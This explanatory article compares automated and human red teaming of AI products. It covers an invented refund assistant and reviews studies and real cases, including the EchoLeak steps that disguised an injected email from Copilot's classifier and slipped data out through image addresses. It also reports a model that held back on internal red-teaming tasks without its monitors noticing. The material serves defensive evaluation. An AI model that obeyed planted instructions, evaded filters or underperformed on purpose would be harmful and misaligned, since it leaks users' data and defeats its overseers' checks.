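# Automated scanning versus manual expert testing of AI products

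## AI products, their flaws and the kinds of tester

An AI product is a model together with its instructions, data sources, connected tools, permissions and the ordinary software around it. Examples include a chatbot on a bank's website and a program that reads a company's mail and files its invoices. Many companies attack their own AI products as an adversary would, to find failures before outsiders do. This practice is called red teaming. Some companies use software to carry out the attacks, some hire people, and some do both.

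The flaws that either method can find depend on how the product works. For example, an invented online shop has a customer-service assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds. Customers can get their money back within 30 days of delivery. If the refunds on one order total more than $100, a member of staff checks that the goods have come back before approving the payment. If the total is $100 or less, the assistant pays at once and the shop trusts the customer to send the goods back.

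### Inside the product

The assistant is built on a general language model that the shop rents from a developer. The shop's own work starts with the instructions, a page or two of text that the model receives before every email. They tell it to be polite, follow the refund rules and never discuss one customer's order with another. The model then receives the retrieved data, meaning the customer's email, the order record and whatever else the assistant fetches in order to answer. Instructions and data reach the model as one input. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that current designs generally require this, which leaves no clear separation between what the owner wrote and what a stranger wrote.

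The tools are functions that the model can call to look up an order, issue a refund or send a reply. Permissions determine what each tool can access and do. The shop's programmers could have let the lookup tool read only the orders of the customer who wrote in. They could also have given it an account that can read the whole order database, which is less work, and nobody would notice the difference in normal use. The product also relies on software that has nothing to do with AI, such as the mail server, the code that opens attachments and the link to the payment company.

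A tester who attacks only the model will get the product wrong, and the error can run in either direction. Sometimes the product is safer than its model. VentureBeat reported in June 2026 that attackers hijacked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a web browser on 31.5% of attempts without the company's safeguards and on 0.5% with them, and that firms building directly on the model do not get those safeguards. (The model has since aged: The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* puts its successor at zero across 129 browser scenarios.)

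An AI product is sometimes less secure than its model. *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, by the security firm NVISO, describes a chatbot that the firm made deliberately weak for a demonstration. The program told the model each user's role and relied on the model to refuse requests that the role did not allow. The code did not check permissions itself, so a user could get access to confidential documents by persuading the model.

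Microsoft's AI Red Team, an in-house group that has attacked more than 100 of the company's AI products, reached the same conclusion. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) warn that attacks aimed only at a model may fail against the finished system, and that testers who ignore its filters, databases and cloud services will probably miss important flaws. They also advise testers to start with the possible harm and work back to the attack. For that, a tester needs the application context: what the product is for, whose data it holds, what it is allowed to do and who could gain by abusing it. The same model might help someone write stories or summarise patients' records, and the second use is far riskier. At the invented shop, the most likely abuser is a customer with an ordinary account who wants money.

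### What can go wrong

A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to produce something its developer forbade. For example, a customer jailbreaks a shop's AI assistant by coaxing it into writing abuse or giving instructions for making a weapon.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the attacker types it to the model and indirect if the attacker hides it in an email, page or file that the model reads. CAISI calls indirect injection "agent hijacking" when the target is an agent, a product that can take actions through tools. The shop's assistant mostly reads email from strangers, so indirect injection is its main exposure.

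People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, which obscures who is harmed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by whom the attack works against. In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's designer, usually to obtain content that is harmful in general. In a prompt injection, a third party works against the user and harms particular people, for example by deleting their files or leaking their private data. The distinction is less clear for direct injection, where the attacker is the user, but it is still a good way to sort results.

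A data leak happens when the product discloses information to someone with no right to it. Excessive permission means that the product can do more than its job requires. OWASP, a community that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes this in a broader category called excessive agency. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives three root causes: tools with unneeded functions, accounts with more access than the task requires, and consequential actions that go ahead without anyone's approval. In one of OWASP's examples, a personal assistant should only summarise its owner's mail, but the developer picked a mail plugin that can also send messages. A hostile email then instructs the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive material and forward it to the attacker. Without the unneeded sending function, the injection could not have sent anything out.

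According to SC Media, these flaws also lead OWASP's 2026 list for applications built on language models, with prompt injection first, then disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency. For that edition, OWASP (2026) checked its experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents.

AI products can also have ordinary software flaws, which would exist even without a model, such as an outdated component, a password left in the source code, or a program that accepts any file it receives. Microsoft's testers found one such flaw in an AI video service that ran an old version of a video-processing component. These flaws usually behave the same way every time, whereas the same email can fail against a model four times and work on the fifth. So a finding, meaning a confirmed flaw with the steps that reproduce it and the harm it allows, takes more work to establish when the model is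 part of it.

### One round of work

A scanner is a program that sends a prepared set of attacks to an AI product and marks the responses. *garak* (2024) introduced an open-source scanner of the same name, modelled on Nmap, a program that sends packets across a network and analyses what comes back. In garak, probes send the prompts and detectors analyse the replies. Against the shop's assistant, a scanner would work through its stock of hostile emails one by one. Suppose one of them contains a well-known injection that asks for the assistant's instructions, and the assistant replies with the full text, including the $100 limit. A detector that looks for passages from the instructions marks a failure. Scanners catch this sort of flaw because the attack is old and matching text is enough to recognise success. The scanner then sends the next email on its list, whether the assistant complied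 or refused.

An automated attacker, usually itself a language model, adapts each attack to the target's last response. Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, describe the common design. One model writes an attack, the target answers, and an evaluator (often another model) marks the answer. The first model then uses the mark to rewrite the attack and try again. For example, the program's goal might be to get a refund on an order that arrived 60 days ago. It first emails a plain request, which the assistant refuses, citing the 30-day rule. It then sends another email disputing the delivery date. If that fails, it might later send a message that appears to come from the shop's own staff. The program stops when the assistant calls the refund tool or the budget runs out.

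The same software can fill either role, depending on its settings. NVISO ran the testing tool promptfoo against its weak chatbot twice, first with attacks that a model wrote for the test, each sent once, and then with a setting that kept revising the attacks. After staff corrected the tool's marking by hand, the chatbot had passed 86.66% of cases in the first run and 73.3% in the second. Those percentages fit a set of only fifteen cases, which would mean the chatbot failed two cases in the first run and four in the second. This is a fair demonstration that revising attacks can expose more failures, but weak evidence of how many more. The hand correction also mattered, because the tool had missed one of the two failures in the first run.

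An expert tester is a skilled person who attacks a product with its purpose and construction in mind, with or without tools. At the shop, the tester would start by reading the refund rules and asking how a customer could profit from them. The $100 limit applies to an order, so the tester needs to know whether the refund tool adds up the refunds on an order or checks each one separately. The tester buys five pans at $80 each, waits for delivery, and asks for a refund on each pan in a separate email. The tool checks each refund separately, so the shop pays out $400 without any member of staff seeing it, and the tester keeps the pans.

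Nothing in those five emails would look like an attack to a detector, because the replies are polite and every refund is within the assistant's limit. An automated attacker might well find the trick if someone told it to get more than $100 out of one order without approval, but that person would have to know the rule, and would already have done much of the expert's work.

Manual and automated testing are less distinct than these descriptions suggest. Nasr and colleagues treat human red teaming as a version of the loop that automated attackers run, with a person instead of a search procedure supplying the next idea. Most experts also use tools. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that Microsoft's AI products grew in number and scope until fully manual testing became impractical, so the company's testing team built PyRIT, a toolkit that generates variations on an attack, runs automated strategies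 and scores the replies. The testers now rely on it heavily, but people still choose the goals and design the attacks that combine several weaknesses. A buyer who reads "manual" in a proposal should therefore ask who picks the targets and who judges the replies, since that matters more than who sends the attacks.

Not every human tester is an expert. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a public contest with 464 participants whose experience varied widely. A small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate effect on the results.

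### Counting successes

Testers usually summarise such work as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that work. To compute it, they need scenarios, which are fixed test situations with a stated attacker position and goal. For example, the attacker can send the shop one email and wants another customer's home address.

Suppose five testers each make ten attempts at each of four scenarios against the shop's assistant, 200 attempts in all. Six attempts work, four obtaining the address and two obtaining a late refund. No attempt works in the other two scenarios, and two of the testers account for all six successes. A seller could truthfully report an attack success rate of 3% per attempt (6 of 200), 50% per scenario (at least one attempt worked in 2 of 4), or 40% per tester (2 of 5 succeeded at least once).

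The literature has not settled on one. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) gives the typical meaning as the proportion of attempts that get through. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, object that the rates in jailbreak studies really describe the share of goals reached, and that the number of tries allowed per goal varies from study to study. The number of tries matters enormously. If one attempt works with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of K attempts works is

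1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, ten attempts give the attacker roughly a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, a hundred give 63%, and 392 give 98%. The figure of 392 comes from a study that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined, in which one method was judged more effective than its rival after its best of 392 responses was compared with a single response from the other.

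The formula holds for a single attack with a fixed chance of success, but it is misleading when applied to the average success rate of several attacks. CAISI repeated a set of hijacking attacks 25 times each and saw the average success rate rise from 57% to 80%. If every attack had a 57% chance of success, 25 tries would have raised the average to almost 100%. Some of the attacks must therefore hardly ever work, however often the attacker repeats them.

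Even a simple success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, participants could try an attack, see the reply, and then decide whether to submit the attack for judging. Their 8,648 successes were about 3% of all the attacks they tried and about 13% of those they submitted.

Errors in marking can also distort the rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that each fail on half of all attacks, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge's mistakes are mostly false alarms on the first system and mostly missed successes on the second.

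None of these counts measures how much harm an attack does. CAISI's set of attacks included both sending a harmless email to a stranger and stealing a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. An average gives the two equal weight. It also gives no weight to a flaw that no scenario covers. The trick with the five pans works every time, for any customer who thinks of it, but it won't change the assistant's attack success rate unless somebody writes a scenario about adding up refunds.

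## Reading a comparison of automated and human attackers

Several research teams have had software and people attack the same AI systems, with conflicting results. Software did better in a 2025 study of hacking puzzles, but people did better in a contest whose results researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in October 2025. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its automated attacker had beaten people by 84% to 13%. Automated attackers improved over that period, but much of the conflict comes from differences in who the people were, how many tries each side had and how the researchers counted a win.

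### Puzzles on the Crucible website

Crucible is a free website where anyone can practise attacking AI systems. In a typical challenge, a model is told never to reveal a secret string, called a flag, and the player wins by getting the model to reveal it. Players can type into a chat window or send attacks from a program, and the site logs both. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts that 1,674 users made on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Its main finding was that automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%.

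Each percentage is the share of user-challenge pairs that succeeded, meaning the user solved the challenge at least once. They are not shares of attempts, since fewer than 2% of all attempts worked. The numbers of solved pairs below follow from the published percentages and the totals for each challenge.

| How the user attacked the challenge | Pairs | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated sessions only | 160 | 123 | 76.9% |
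| Automated and manual sessions | 187 | 118 | 63.1% |
| Any automation (sum of the two rows above) | 347 | 241 | 69.5% |
| Manual sessions only | 6,280 | 2,992 | 47.6% |

The 69.5% rate includes work by hand in more than half of the "automated" pairs. If a user's program failed and the user then found the answer by typing, the pair still counted as a success for automation. Mulla and colleagues recommend combining human creativity with automated search, which may be good advice, but their mixed pairs did 14 points worse than the purely automated ones. People probably switch methods when they are stuck, in which case the mixed pairs contain the harder cases and the gap is not evidence for or against the advice.

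Nobody asked the users how they worked. The authors inferred it from the logs, by cutting each user's activity into sessions (a pause of more than five minutes starts a new one) and labelling the sessions in three steps. They began with fixed rules: more than 1,000 requests meant automated, 10 or fewer meant manual, and more than 40 requests within a minute meant automated. Next they trained a statistical classifier, which relied most on the number of requests. Finally they had two language models, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, read the likely cases, and treated a session as automated if either model flagged it. They ended with 868 automated sessions out of 19,823. (The arithmetic is slightly off somewhere, because GPT-4o alone flagged 881.)

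The study used the number of requests to help decide whether an attacker was automated or manual. Someone who types six prompts and gives up without success counts as a manual failure. Someone who types steadily all evening may be labeled automated, and the authors concede that they probably mislabeled some people this way. Persistence helps any attacker, so using it to define "automated" can make automation look more effective than it is.

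Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8 per manual one. The larger figure can't hold for all 868 automated sessions, which would then contain over 400,000 attempts, nearly twice the whole data set. If the manual figure is right, the total allows about 72 attempts per automated session, still nine times as many. An attacker whose every attempt had the data set's average chance of working, 1.97%, would succeed at least once 15% of the time with 8 attempts and 76% of the time with 72. Real challenges vary far too much in difficulty for these percentages to describe actual attackers, but they show that persistence alone could produce a gap in success rates as wide as the reported one.

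The comparison also reflects differences in skill. The median user made 18 attempts, and 41.1% of users never solved a challenge. Competitions at the Black Hat security conference and in Singapore brought people to the site, and Singapore had the largest national group of users. Many of the manual players were probably casual visitors. A user who writes an attack program is likely to be a more skilled and determined attacker to begin with.

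The authors admit to selection effects of another kind. A user who can solve a challenge by hand in five minutes has no reason to automate it, and a user stuck on a hard one has every reason. This is why their finding that manual solves were faster needs care. The median manual solve took 1.5 minutes and the median automated one 11.6, but the manual median comes largely from puzzles that gave way at once. (Mulla and colleagues call this 5.2 times faster, though their two medians give nearly eight.)

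Results for single challenges are even less reliable. In "popcorn", a chatbot sits in front of a database and the player must read a hidden table. The paper reports that automated solves of popcorn took 82 minutes and manual solves took 167, but its table lists no manual solves. Only about four people tried it purely by hand. In a similar database challenge, "librarian", manual users did better, with 41% solving it compared with 25% of those using automation, but that 25% is one user out of four.

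Automation had the higher solve rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, so the choice of which challenges to automate doesn't explain the overall gap. One automated session on the popcorn challenge failed 613 times, more than most people would have tried, before succeeding with a request that slightly misspelled the hidden table's name. On another challenge, a person got the flag on the twelfth attempt by turning the request into a guessing game.

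All seven authors work at Dreadnode, which built Crucible and makes software for AI red teaming, so the company stands to gain if readers conclude that software does it better. To their credit, they published enough detail for anyone to do the sums above. Those sums support the modest claim that a program that keeps trying gets more flags out of older models (mostly GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral, an open model) than a casual player does, but they include no measurement of expert testers.

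### The same 29 scenarios, counted in different ways

Nasr and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison. Their main purpose was to attack 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They used several kinds of automated attacker and a public contest, and had results from both for 29 scenarios. In each scenario, an AI agent worked on an office or travel task and read some text that the attacker controlled. Automated and human attackers had the same goal in each scenario, such as getting the agent to email a stranger.

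The automated attacker was a search program that used the usual pair of language models, one to write the attacks and one to grade the results. It kept a varied set of promising attacks and had the first model improve on them, with a limit of 800 queries to the target per scenario. The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

Together, the participants broke all 29 scenarios, while the search program broke 20 (69%). The comparison with individuals is closer. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke about 22 (75%), and the other two broke fewer than the program. The difference of about two scenarios between the best participant and the program is too small to establish that either is better.

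The crowd's perfect score is the best result from hundreds of people, and small chances of success add up over many people just as they do over many attempts. The search program had only one run per scenario. Its results varied a lot between runs, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several runs would help it significantly, but nobody knows how many of its nine failures would have remained after a second run. The researchers also describe people as needing fewer queries, with the best participant needing as few as 50. That appears to be the count for the quickest winner, and it excludes the queries everyone else used on the same scenario.

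The individual testers' results are the relevant ones for a company hiring one tester for a fortnight. If a company's product is open to the public, the crowd's results matter, because many people will attack the product whether or not the company hires a crowd to test it.

Some conditions favoured the software, which makes the people's result more impressive. The contestants did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. The search program got richer feedback. When the defence was a detector that screens incoming text, the program received the detector's verdict and confidence score after each try. The contest also paid $200 for the shortest working injection on each challenge, so some of the human effort went into shortening attacks that already worked.

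The share of contest submissions that succeeded is close to useless for comparing attackers. On one travel scenario, the rate against GPT-5 rounds to 0.0%, although contestants defeated every challenge in the study. On another scenario, 9.3% of submissions beat Gemini 2.5 Flash when it had no defence, and 23.8% beat it with the PromptGuard detector switched on. The detector can hardly have helped the attackers. More likely, the people who attacked the two versions had different amounts of practice, and some brought injections they had already used successfully elsewhere.

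The study also shows how a scanner can miss vulnerabilities. The benchmark that supplied the scenarios includes a fixed attack text, like those a scanner sends. This text never worked against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. The search program broke 75% of its test cases against the same model undefended, with a median of 58 queries for the cases it broke. A scanner that sent only the fixed text would have missed these vulnerabilities and reported no problems. The search program's success also depended on the target. It reached 100% against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, and between 47% and 81% against GPT-5 Mini, depending on the defence.

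These authors' interests differ from those behind the Crucible paper. The two who organised the contest belong to HackAPrompt, which runs such competitions, and most of the others work for AI companies that use both methods.

### GPT-Red and the replica arena

OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑Red* (15 July 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained only to find attacks that work on other models. The model learned through self-play, in which an attacker and a group of defenders train together by playing against each other. Each practice situation specifies what the attacker controls, perhaps the body of an email or a banner on a web page, and what counts as a successful attack.

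Suppose one of the situations resembled the invented shop. GPT-Red writes an email to a defender model playing the shop's assistant. If the assistant pays a refund that it shouldn't, GPT-Red earns a reward. If the assistant ignores the planted instruction and also completes its original task, the defender earns one. Without the second condition, a defender could win by refusing everything. Training adjusts both models towards whatever earned them rewards. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied ones. *GPT-Red*, the research paper on the project (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), reports using computing power on the scale of some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs (the training a model gets after it has learned from raw text).

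OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on scenarios it had not trained on. OpenAI rebuilt the indirect prompt injection arena, a public contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, on its own systems, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of the scenarios and people on 13%.

Judging that gap requires knowing what the human attackers in the original arena had to do. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. Each of the contest's 41 scenarios gave the attacker control of one piece of text and named one harmful action to make the agent take. In 34 of them, the agent's visible reply also had to satisfy a language model acting as judge. The judge always checked that the reply kept the attack hidden from the user, and sometimes that it gave the user a false explanation. Against robust models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, between about half and three quarters of the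 attacks that triggered the harmful action then failed the reply check. OpenAI's announcement does not mention whether the replica kept this check for both human and automated attackers.

Effort was also uneven. GPT-5.1 joined the arena only for its last wave and drew the fewest attempts of any model. Participants picked their own targets from a list of disguised names, so nobody was assigned to try every scenario against GPT-5.1, whereas OpenAI could run GPT-Red on each one. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, describes such contests as a way to assess how secure AI systems are under attack. The arena was built to rank models and is poorly suited to comparing attackers.

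OpenAI's 13% figure for human attackers cannot be the arena's own result counted in the usual way, where a scenario counts as broken if anyone broke it. In the arena, people broke Claude Opus 4.5 in the smallest share of scenarios, 13 of 37 (35%), so they must have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 35% of the scenarios it faced. A later benchmark supports this. Dziemian and colleagues sampled at most nine successful attacks per model and scenario for it and ended up with 109 against GPT-5.1, which requires at least 13 different scenarios.

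The 13% figure for human red teamers might come from a new and smaller group of people, from a limit on attempts, from an average over individuals, or from replaying old human attacks on the replica, where some would fail the second time. About 13% of the attacks submitted in the arena also succeeded, but that figure covers all 13 models and the match may be a coincidence. The announcement does not give the number of people, the attempts allowed to either side or the rule for counting a scenario as broken. Appen, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, also notes that the disclosure omits the attack sets, the graders, the confidence intervals and the results for each scenario, and warns against reading 84% to 13% as a general ranking of automated and human red teamers.

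The result still deserves to be taken seriously. GPT-Red broke nearly every model that OpenAI tried it on, including GPT-5.5, and it outperformed GPT-5.5 prompted to act as the attacker in ten data-theft scenarios. It also took over a live vending-machine agent, and OpenAI credits an early version with a new type of attack. It is believable that a heavily trained attacker can outdo contest entrants on fixed scenarios, but the size of the gap is not a figure to quote.

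The result has two further limits for anyone applying it to their own product. First, OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use, so its 84% can't be assumed for a commercial tool, and the comparison with a prompted GPT-5.5 suggests that a good part of GPT-Red's strength comes from its special training. Second, GPT-Red is a weaker test of the models that OpenAI has since trained on its attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, so a different attacker, human or automated, would reveal more about its remaining weaknesses. OpenAI plans to keep using human and outside red teamers alongside GPT-Red.

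Automated attackers can also underperform without anyone noticing. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that a later OpenAI model quietly did worse on safety research tasks such as red teaming, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. When a study uses a general-purpose model as its attacker, a poor score may therefore mean the target is strong or the attacker held back. Trying the attacker on a system with known flaws would help tell the two apart.

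### Forty-seven flaws against twelve

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, December 2025) reports the most lopsided result against human experts. Its program starts from a stock of known attacks, has a language model write new ones and keeps mutating those that do well. On GPT-OSS-20B, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download, the program found 47 confirmed flaws and "manual expert red-teaming" found 12.

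The manual experts were three AI safety specialists who followed a structured protocol and had the same query budget as the program. An equal budget should offset software's advantage in volume, but only if people can use it. The program's standard setting allowed 1,000 prompts, and if the experts' budget was similar, that is a lot for three people to write by hand. The target was also a model on its own, not one deployed by a business, so the experts had little chance to use any skill at working out what a product is for and who would profit from abusing it.

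With the same budget, a fixed list of familiar attack templates from public collections found 18 flaws, 50% more than the three experts. This raises the question of which methods the count favours. Wei and colleagues defined six kinds of misbehaviour, including deliberate underperformance and the gaming of evaluation scores, and built an automatic detector for them. Their program then searched for high scores from that detector. Experts later confirmed the findings, and the same marking scheme applied to every method, but the program was searching directly for what its makers had decided to count.

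A known problem with searching against a score is that the attacker can raise it without revealing anything about the defence. When Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker in a similar way, it learned to raise its score by repeating the target phrase many times, so they checked all their attacks by hand.

The labels need checking too. Wei and colleagues count invented information as well as real disclosures as "data exfiltration". In their example, a prompt that claimed authority and a harmless research purpose got the model to produce realistic but fabricated personal data. They argue, reasonably, that convincing fakes can still mislead people. But at the invented shop, a leak means that a stranger learns a real customer's address, so a buyer who read "7 data exfiltration vulnerabilities" would picture something much worse than what the model did.

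The paper's estimate of about $12.50 per flaw covers computing and access to models, but not the experts who confirmed and scored the findings. The study is good evidence that the program outperforms simpler programs on this detector, but weak evidence about what skilled testers can do with a product.

### Conversations in 2024

Older material often cites *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, an August 2024 paper by Li, Han and colleagues. It reported that people broke defended models on more than 70% of the requests in HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Previously reported success rates for automated attacks against the same defences were in the single digits.

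The people, however, could lead the model towards the forbidden request over several turns, while the automated attacks had only one message. The study therefore can't separate the effect of having a conversation from the effect of having a human attacker. It does show that a defence can look excellent against single messages and fail once the attacker can reply.

Since then, automated attackers have become able to adapt to a target's responses. The trained attacker that Nasr and colleagues used in 2025 had 32 sessions per request, and in each session it could revise its attack over five rounds based on the target's replies. On HarmBench requests it succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains a model to resist jailbreaks, and 98% of the time against a defence that adds an optimised instruction to the prompt. The targets differ from those of 2024, so the results do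 not show a trend. But the 2024 result no longer supports a claim that automated attacks succeed less than 10% of the time on this kind of task.

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues wrote that human experts routinely outperformed existing automated attacks. Nine months later, OpenAI reported the reverse for its own automated attacker. Comparisons in this field go out of date within about a year, so one of the first things to look for is the date of the experiment, which may be well before the date of publication.

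### Goals chosen in advance

In all of these studies, the attackers' goals were set before they began. Crucible's players knew they had to find a flag or produce a phrase. Participants in the arena knew the exact action they had to trigger, including the tool and the values to pass to it, and could read the agent's conversation up to that point. Each of GPT-Red's practice situations had its own definition of a successful attack. The studies therefore measure how well an attacker reaches a known target, not who would notice an unknown flaw, such as a refund tool that fails to add up the refunds on an order.

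Wei and colleagues allowed the most freedom, because any failure within their six categories could count. The breadth of the automated search depended on that list, which people had written. With a rule that forced the program to cover the categories, it found flaws in all six. Without the rule it still found 44 flaws, nearly as many, but they all came from two categories.

Nasr and colleagues' search program tried disguises, encodings, other languages and fake system messages without any human guidance. The researchers noticed no completely new strategy among its attacks. This hardly matters for breaking a known target, since a reworded old trick does the same damage, but it would matter a good deal if the task were to find a kind of flaw that nobody had listed.

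### Questions to put to any comparison

- Who were the people? Website visitors, contest entrants and hired specialists are three different yardsticks, and "manual" can mean any of them.
- How many tries and how many separate runs did each side have on each scenario? For a group of people, ask for the total and not only for what the quickest winner spent.
- Did the researchers pool the people's results? If they did, ask how the best individual and a typical one performed, and how many people attempted every scenario.
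- What did each side know about the model and its defences, and what feedback did it get after a failed attempt?
- Did the same rule decide success for both sides, and did a person check the automatic marks? If the software could search against the marking scheme, the check matters even more.
- When did the test take place, against which version of the target, and had the target's makers already trained it on this attacker's attacks?
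- Can the reader obtain the same automated attacker, and is there evidence that it was trying?
- Who paid for the study, and what do they sell?
- Which flaws did only one side find? Two totals can be equal while the lists behind them barely overlap.
- Who chose the goals, and would a tester have got any credit for a flaw outside them?

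## Tracing serious findings to the tool or person that made them

Researchers gave every attacker in those comparisons a goal, so the comparisons measured only part of a tester's work. Published accounts of flaws in real AI products cover more of it, because the finders sometimes describe how they got from a first idea to a proven flaw. These accounts are anecdotes selected by the people who publish them, but better public evidence on whether tools or people do the rest of the work is hard to find.

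The trick with the five pans illustrates the six steps of finding a serious flaw. The tester chose a goal (money from the shop without anyone's approval), noticed a weak point (the $100 limit might apply to each refund rather than to the whole order) and invented an attack (five separate emails). The attack needed no refining because the first version worked. The tester also combined the flaw with another, that the shop pays small refunds before the goods come back. Finally, the tester recognised that the five polite replies added up to a $400 loss. Few real findings need all six steps, and few accounts make clear whether a person or a tool did each one.

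### Microsoft's published cases

Microsoft's AI Red Team found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in an AI video service. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the testers scanned the services behind the application, made a malicious playlist file, uploaded it, and watched for a reply containing details of internal resources. The file made the server send requests on the attacker's behalf to resources that an outsider could not reach, an attack called server-side request forgery. Microsoft then updated FFmpeg and moved it to an environment without network access.

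This finding took little invention. The type of flaw was well known, and a program probably did the scanning, although the account doesn't name one. A conventional security scanner that compares software versions with a list of known flaws could have flagged it. An AI scanner that only sends prompts would have missed it, because the attack arrives in an uploaded file and doesn't involve the model. The main human contribution was deciding that an AI product was worth searching for ordinary flaws.

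The image generator produced biased pictures without any attacker. The testers wrote prompts about people in common situations, such as a secretary talking to a boss, and left out everyone's gender so that the model had to choose. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. One picture of a male boss and a female secretary breaks no rule. The harm lies in the proportions across all 50, so a scanner that marks one response at a time can't detect it. Once a person has thought of leaving out the gender, a program could send the prompts and, by now, probably label the pictures too. Bullwinkel and colleagues print four sample pictures but no counts, so readers learn the method but not how much bias the testers found.

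In another operation, testers posed as users in distress and held long conversations with a chatbot about losing a loved one, seeking mental health advice or harming themselves. Microsoft doesn't report how the chatbot replied, so the case is better evidence about judging harm than about finding it. The testers were still working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine to write guidelines on which replies are acceptable and what harm the others could do. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models judged hate speech well enough but were less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine. They also argue that only people can assess the full range of conversations users might have, an opinion based on their experience with models from 2024.

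Bullwinkel and colleagues describe their best example of combining flaws in a single sentence. The testers wrote prompts in a language with little training text and used them to learn the names of a product's internal functions. They then planted an indirect injection that made the product write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract users' private data. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the testers wrote the injections by hand, so this is one of the few cases where the method is beyond doubt.

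### What OpenAI's outside testers noticed

OpenAI has brought in outside specialists to test its major models since 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company organises this testing and its results.

One finding concerned the defences against sexually explicit pictures in DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. Testers got round them with "visual synonyms", innocent things that look like forbidden ones, as ketchup looks like blood. The filter allowed the words, but the picture looked much like what the filter was meant to stop. OpenAI strengthened the defences before release. OpenAI set the goal, since it already banned such pictures and wanted to know whether the ban held. The testers came up with the method, which depends on knowing how people will see a picture.

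The other result was an accident. While testers were talking to GPT-4o, a model that listens and speaks, it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. Nobody had asked for this, so finding it didn't require devising an attack. Somebody had to hear it and understand that it mattered. A program checking only the words of the reply would have found nothing wrong. Ahmad and colleagues connect the behavior to fraud and impersonation, and add that the assistant should keep to its preset voices regardless.

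OpenAI's staff usually draw up the initial list of areas to test, because they know the model and its early results, and outside testers then narrow or widen it. Staff also decide afterwards whether each reported example breaks an existing policy. If no policy covers it, they have to consider writing one or changing how the model should behave. Recognising harm therefore involved at least two groups, since the people who noticed something odd were not the ones who decided whether it was a problem for the company.

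OpenAI then turned people's findings into automated tests. The voice recordings helped it build tests that detect when the model strays from its preset voice. For DALL-E 3, staff had GPT-4 write more prompts like the testers' and used another GPT-4 program to check that the system refused or safely rewrote each request. If one of these tests catches the same flaw in a later model, its log will list the program as the source and omit the person who first noticed the problem.

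Ahmad and colleagues credit "red teamers" as a group and don't describe how any one of them worked. Some testers in OpenAI's campaigns could send prompts from a program, so the visual synonyms might have come from a script that ran through word lists. Since this was 2022, though, a person trying one idea after another seems more likely.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's email, files and chats. Only employees can use it. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security firm Aim Security, told Microsoft about a flaw they named EchoLeak, which let a stranger steal data through Copilot by sending one email, and Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025).

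The theft starts when an employee asks Copilot an ordinary question. Copilot searches the company's material for anything relevant and retrieves the stranger's email along with confidential documents. Instructions in the email make Copilot put the most sensitive item available to it into the address of an image in its reply. When the employee's browser tries to load the image, it sends the data to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

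*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the team found the vulnerability, including the ideas that failed. Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected instructions, so the researchers worded their email as if it were addressed to a human colleague and never mentioned AI. To get the data out, they first considered a link. Copilot removed links to outside addresses, but they found that its filter missed a less common way of writing them. A link still needs a click, so they switched to an image, which browsers load automatically. The browser blocked the image because Microsoft allowed images only from a list of approved addresses.

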